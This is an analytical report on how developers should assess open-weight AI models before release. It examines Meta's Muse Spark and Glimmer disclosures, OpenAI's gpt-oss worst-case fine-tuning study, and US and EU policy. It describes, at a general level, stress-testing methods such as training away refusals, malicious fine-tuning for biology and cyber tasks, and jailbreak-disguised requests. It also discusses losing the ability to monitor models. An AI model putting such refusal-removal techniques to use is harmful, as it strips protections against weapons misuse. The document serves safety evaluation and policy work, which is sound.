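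The gap between open-weight models and the frontier, which supporters of lighter assessment often cite, varies by danger. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, Muse Spark 1.1, the predecessor of the model whose weights Meta has since published, solved five of 869 tasks within two hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. On virology troubleshooting, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 52.1%. A year's lag in hacking could give defenders time to fix their software before the ability becomes freely available. A lag helps little if they don't use that time, or if the danger is biological and no quick fix exists.

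Openness can also strengthen defences and research. *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, an Indian Express editorial, notes that open-weight models can help people find security flaws where the restrictions on proprietary models get in the way. Open weights may also suit a hospital or power company that is unwilling to send its code to an outside service. But a developer can instead give selected defenders a hosted version with fewer restrictions, and Meta's framework says the company will consider this for models with strong hacking abilities. This provides some of the defensive benefit without giving attackers the model. Openness does benefit research, although much of that benefit comes after the decision to release.

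These benefits are reasons to accept some risk from a release, but a developer has to measure that risk before it can weigh the benefits against it. Low marginal risk can justify a shorter assessment when a model is clearly weaker than one already available, but the developer still has to test the model enough to show that it is weaker. The evidence therefore favours the third view, in which the acceptable level of risk stays the same and the tests change.

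### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues offer a simple way to apply this. They ask whether the model has dangerous capabilities before safeguards, and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests after them. The answers give four combinations:

| Dangerous capabilities | Refusals | Hosted service | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
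| None found | Weak | May be safe | May be safe |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | No |
| Found | Weak | Not without stronger safeguards | No |

Hosting a model may be suitable when releasing it openly is not, but only if the model has dangerous capabilities and strong refusals, and the host is careful about letting customers train it further.

In the open-release column, refusals do not affect whether a developer can publish the weights. A low refusal rate is still worth reporting because it is a sign that the company's methods may fail on its next, more capable model, and because most people will use the model without modifying it.

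The scheme is too simple in some ways. Dangerous capability is a matter of degree, and tests can fail to find it. Someone who cares mainly about marginal risk would also want the scheme to treat a dangerous model differently if it is no more capable than several already available. Bowen and colleagues would presumably reply that releasing those earlier models was a mistake too.

A developer can change whether an open release needs a stricter assessment by removing the dangerous ability. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in doing this by filtering the training data, but calls it an open research question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. They could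 still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering would offer less protection against an attacker who already had the right documents.

### Muse Spark 1.1 without Meta's safeguards

Muse Spark 1.1 shows what these combinations mean in practice. In July 2026 Meta rated the unprotected model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons and could not rule out the same rating for cyber attacks. After safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted model. The second rating depends on several kinds of protection, which would fare differently if Meta published the weights:

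| Safeguard | After a release of the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Present in the original, but users can train them away |
| Filters that block dangerous requests and answers | Present only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Action against people who persistently misuse the model | Gone, unless a hosting company does it |
| Analysis of users' behaviour over long periods | Gone for private copies, and harder across many hosts |

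Of the safeguards, only the refusals would remain in the released weights, and they would not stop someone able to retrain the model. An assessment of an open version of Muse Spark 1.1 would therefore have to start from "high risk" for weapons and a possible "high risk" for cyber attacks. The "moderate or lower" rating is for the hosted service and can't simply be applied to the weights.

Individual scores need the same care. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% in English and 96.8% when Meta disguised them with known jailbreak methods. Meta measured both with its filters switched on, so neither score shows how the model behaves without them. AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests to a model with tools, is more relevant to an open release because Meta ran it without filters. Attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time, though that figure would apply only to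 unmodified copies of the model.

Meta also wrote its example of an acceptable BioTIER result with hosted models in mind. The model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of ordinary requests, and at least 40% under each of a typical set of attacks. It could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests under the most effective of these attacks. A host might catch someone who keeps trying, but nobody would notice repeated attempts on a private computer. Muse Spark 1.1 did far better than this minimum, so this criticism applies only to the example.

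Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control rating needs less adjustment, since Meta gave it without relying on safeguards. Meta also thinks loss-of-control risks are about equally likely with any type of deployment. But one failure Meta wants to prevent is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, and an open release gives up Meta's own monitoring. Users can monitor their copies, but Meta can't make them do so.

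### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. People who downloaded the model could remove safeguards that would have applied to a hosted one. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, and described the work in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which it published with the model on August 5, 2025.

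OpenAI's researchers used malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They let it browse the web during this training. For cyber attacks, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a programming environment.

OpenAI then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework for both biology and cyber attacks. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI also compared it with open-weight models that people could already download, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models, but would not advance them substantially. Both findings contributed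 to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Using two comparisons was a good choice. Comparing the modified model with o3 helps show whether it was dangerous in itself, and the comparison with other open-weight models helps show how much risk the release added. A developer that makes only the second comparison could release a dangerous model because similar ones were already available.

Outside reviewers, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, examined the method before release. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others. This was more scrutiny than Meta reported for any Llama release. But the reviewers assessed the method without repeating the work, so outsiders still had to take OpenAI's word that its researchers had trained the model as well as they could.

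The study has other limits. It tested the model's knowledge and skill, not whether the model helped people do more in a laboratory. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI judged o3 correctly, and less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biology as a precaution. Attackers can also keep training the model for years after OpenAI stopped, using better methods. The result is therefore an estimate of what a skilled, well-equipped team could achieve at the time, not a true "worst case", but it is still much closer to the danger of an open release than a test with the model's refusals intact.

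Thinking Machines Lab did something similar for Inkling in 2026. It ran its own safety tests, trained the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for weapons and cyber risks, and Apollo Research tested for loss of control. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to existing open-weight models. It also acknowledged that matching those models is not enough by itself to show that a model is safe.

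### What Meta published for its open-weight models

Llama 4 came out four months before gpt-oss, too early for Meta to copy OpenAI's study, but Meta could have used the same basic method because researchers had been training the refusals out of Llama models since 2023. By the time Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had both published examples of this method.

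| | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk | No scores or rating | Six scores and a rating, with three other open-weight models for comparison |
| Cyber attacks | A verdict in words | A rating inferred from Muse Spark's |
| Loss of control | Not reported | A rating inferred from Muse Spark's |
| Version trained to be more dangerous | Not reported | Not reported |

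Glimmer's card is clearly better because readers can see its chemical and biological scores and compare them with those of similar models. Meta also ran its tests of the bottlenecks that a real attacker would face, but it reports only the resulting rating, "moderate or lower", and not the scores.

In Glimmer's card, Meta doesn't mention testing a modified version of the model. It refers readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods, which included using a helpful-only model for the most sensitive weapons tests. If Meta did the same for Glimmer, its tests covered an attacker who removes the refusals, but not one who trains the model further, for example in virology. Meta published Glimmer's full weights "for fine-tuning and research", so it expected people to modify them.

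Meta promises in its framework to do such training before an open release, to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. The promise covers only "Frontier AI", and Meta says Glimmer doesn't qualify because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. This exemption is defensible for Glimmer, which was no better than its peers. But small models keep improving, and Glimmer already scored well above both human experts and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick on virology troubleshooting. Under the same rule, a future small model could be dangerous and still be exempt because Meta's best model was stronger.

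The exemption should not apply to Muse Spark Open. Its weights come from Muse Spark 1.2, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. Meta defines Frontier AI to include models likely to be at least as advanced as one it has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. It made that judgment about Muse Spark 1.1's chemical and biological abilities, and 1.2 is the next version.

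Meta says Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release and showed strong safeguards. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta added safety training because people can modify open weights. However, people can train away the new refusals along with the old ones. The training helps against casual misuse, but to support a "moderate or lower" rating, Meta would need to show that the refusals survive retraining or that the model never had the dangerous ability.

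Meta's announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results, but doesn't explain how an open model so closely related to Muse Spark 1.1 met the thresholds. The most useful addition to Meta's promised report would be the model's rating after Meta's staff had tried to retrain it for harm.

### American and European policy

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president on technology policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The report's test was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add compared with closed models and other existing technology.

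The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. This advice depended on continued monitoring and didn't say that developers could test open-weight models less, though people sometimes cite it as an endorsement of open release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

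The EU's AI Act treats the most capable open-weight models more like closed ones. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Protecting the weights from theft has little point, however, once they are public.

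The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the limit. Llama 4 probably fell below it. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, which gives:

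6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24

This estimate excludes the computation for a larger model that Meta used to help train Llama 4, and regulators can also designate a model that falls below the limit. Still, the estimate shows that computation is a rough guide to danger. Newer models can do more with less computation, so a test based on measured abilities would suit open releases better.

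The duties took effect in August 2025. For models already on the market then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Muse Spark Open doesn't have this extra time. If it exceeds the limit, which seems likely given its size and ability, Meta must meet the duties in Europe even though it refused to sign the voluntary code.

### What to add and what to leave out

Before publishing the weights of a model near the frontier, a developer should add the following to the assessment it would do for a hosted one:

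- Train away the refusals, check that the model now answers, and run the dangerous capability tests on that version.
- Train the model further on biology and on cyber attacks. Describe the method in general terms, and publish the scores and roughly how much effort the training took.
- Test with the best agent software available, and leave a margin below the risk threshold for better software later.
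- Compare the retrained model with a closed model whose risk level is known and with the strongest open-weight models, using the same effort for each.
- State what hardware the model needs, and whether it puts an existing danger within reach of more people.
- Base the final risk rating only on protections that survive when someone retrains the model and runs it privately.
- Let outsiders review the retraining before release, and publish the full report no later than the weights.

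The developer could leave out or shorten some other parts:

- It need not test account bans, user monitoring or filters that it won't be running. Companies that host the model should test their own.
- It can report fewer jailbreak results, because the main rating already assumes that attackers have removed the refusals. Basic refusal rates are still useful to people who build products on the model.
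- It need not explain how it will protect the published weights from theft, although it should protect them until release and keep any version trained for harm secure afterwards.
- For a small model, it can skip long studies with human participants if the retrained version is clearly weaker than a model that has already passed an open-weight assessment. A comparison with a model that is merely available to download is not enough.
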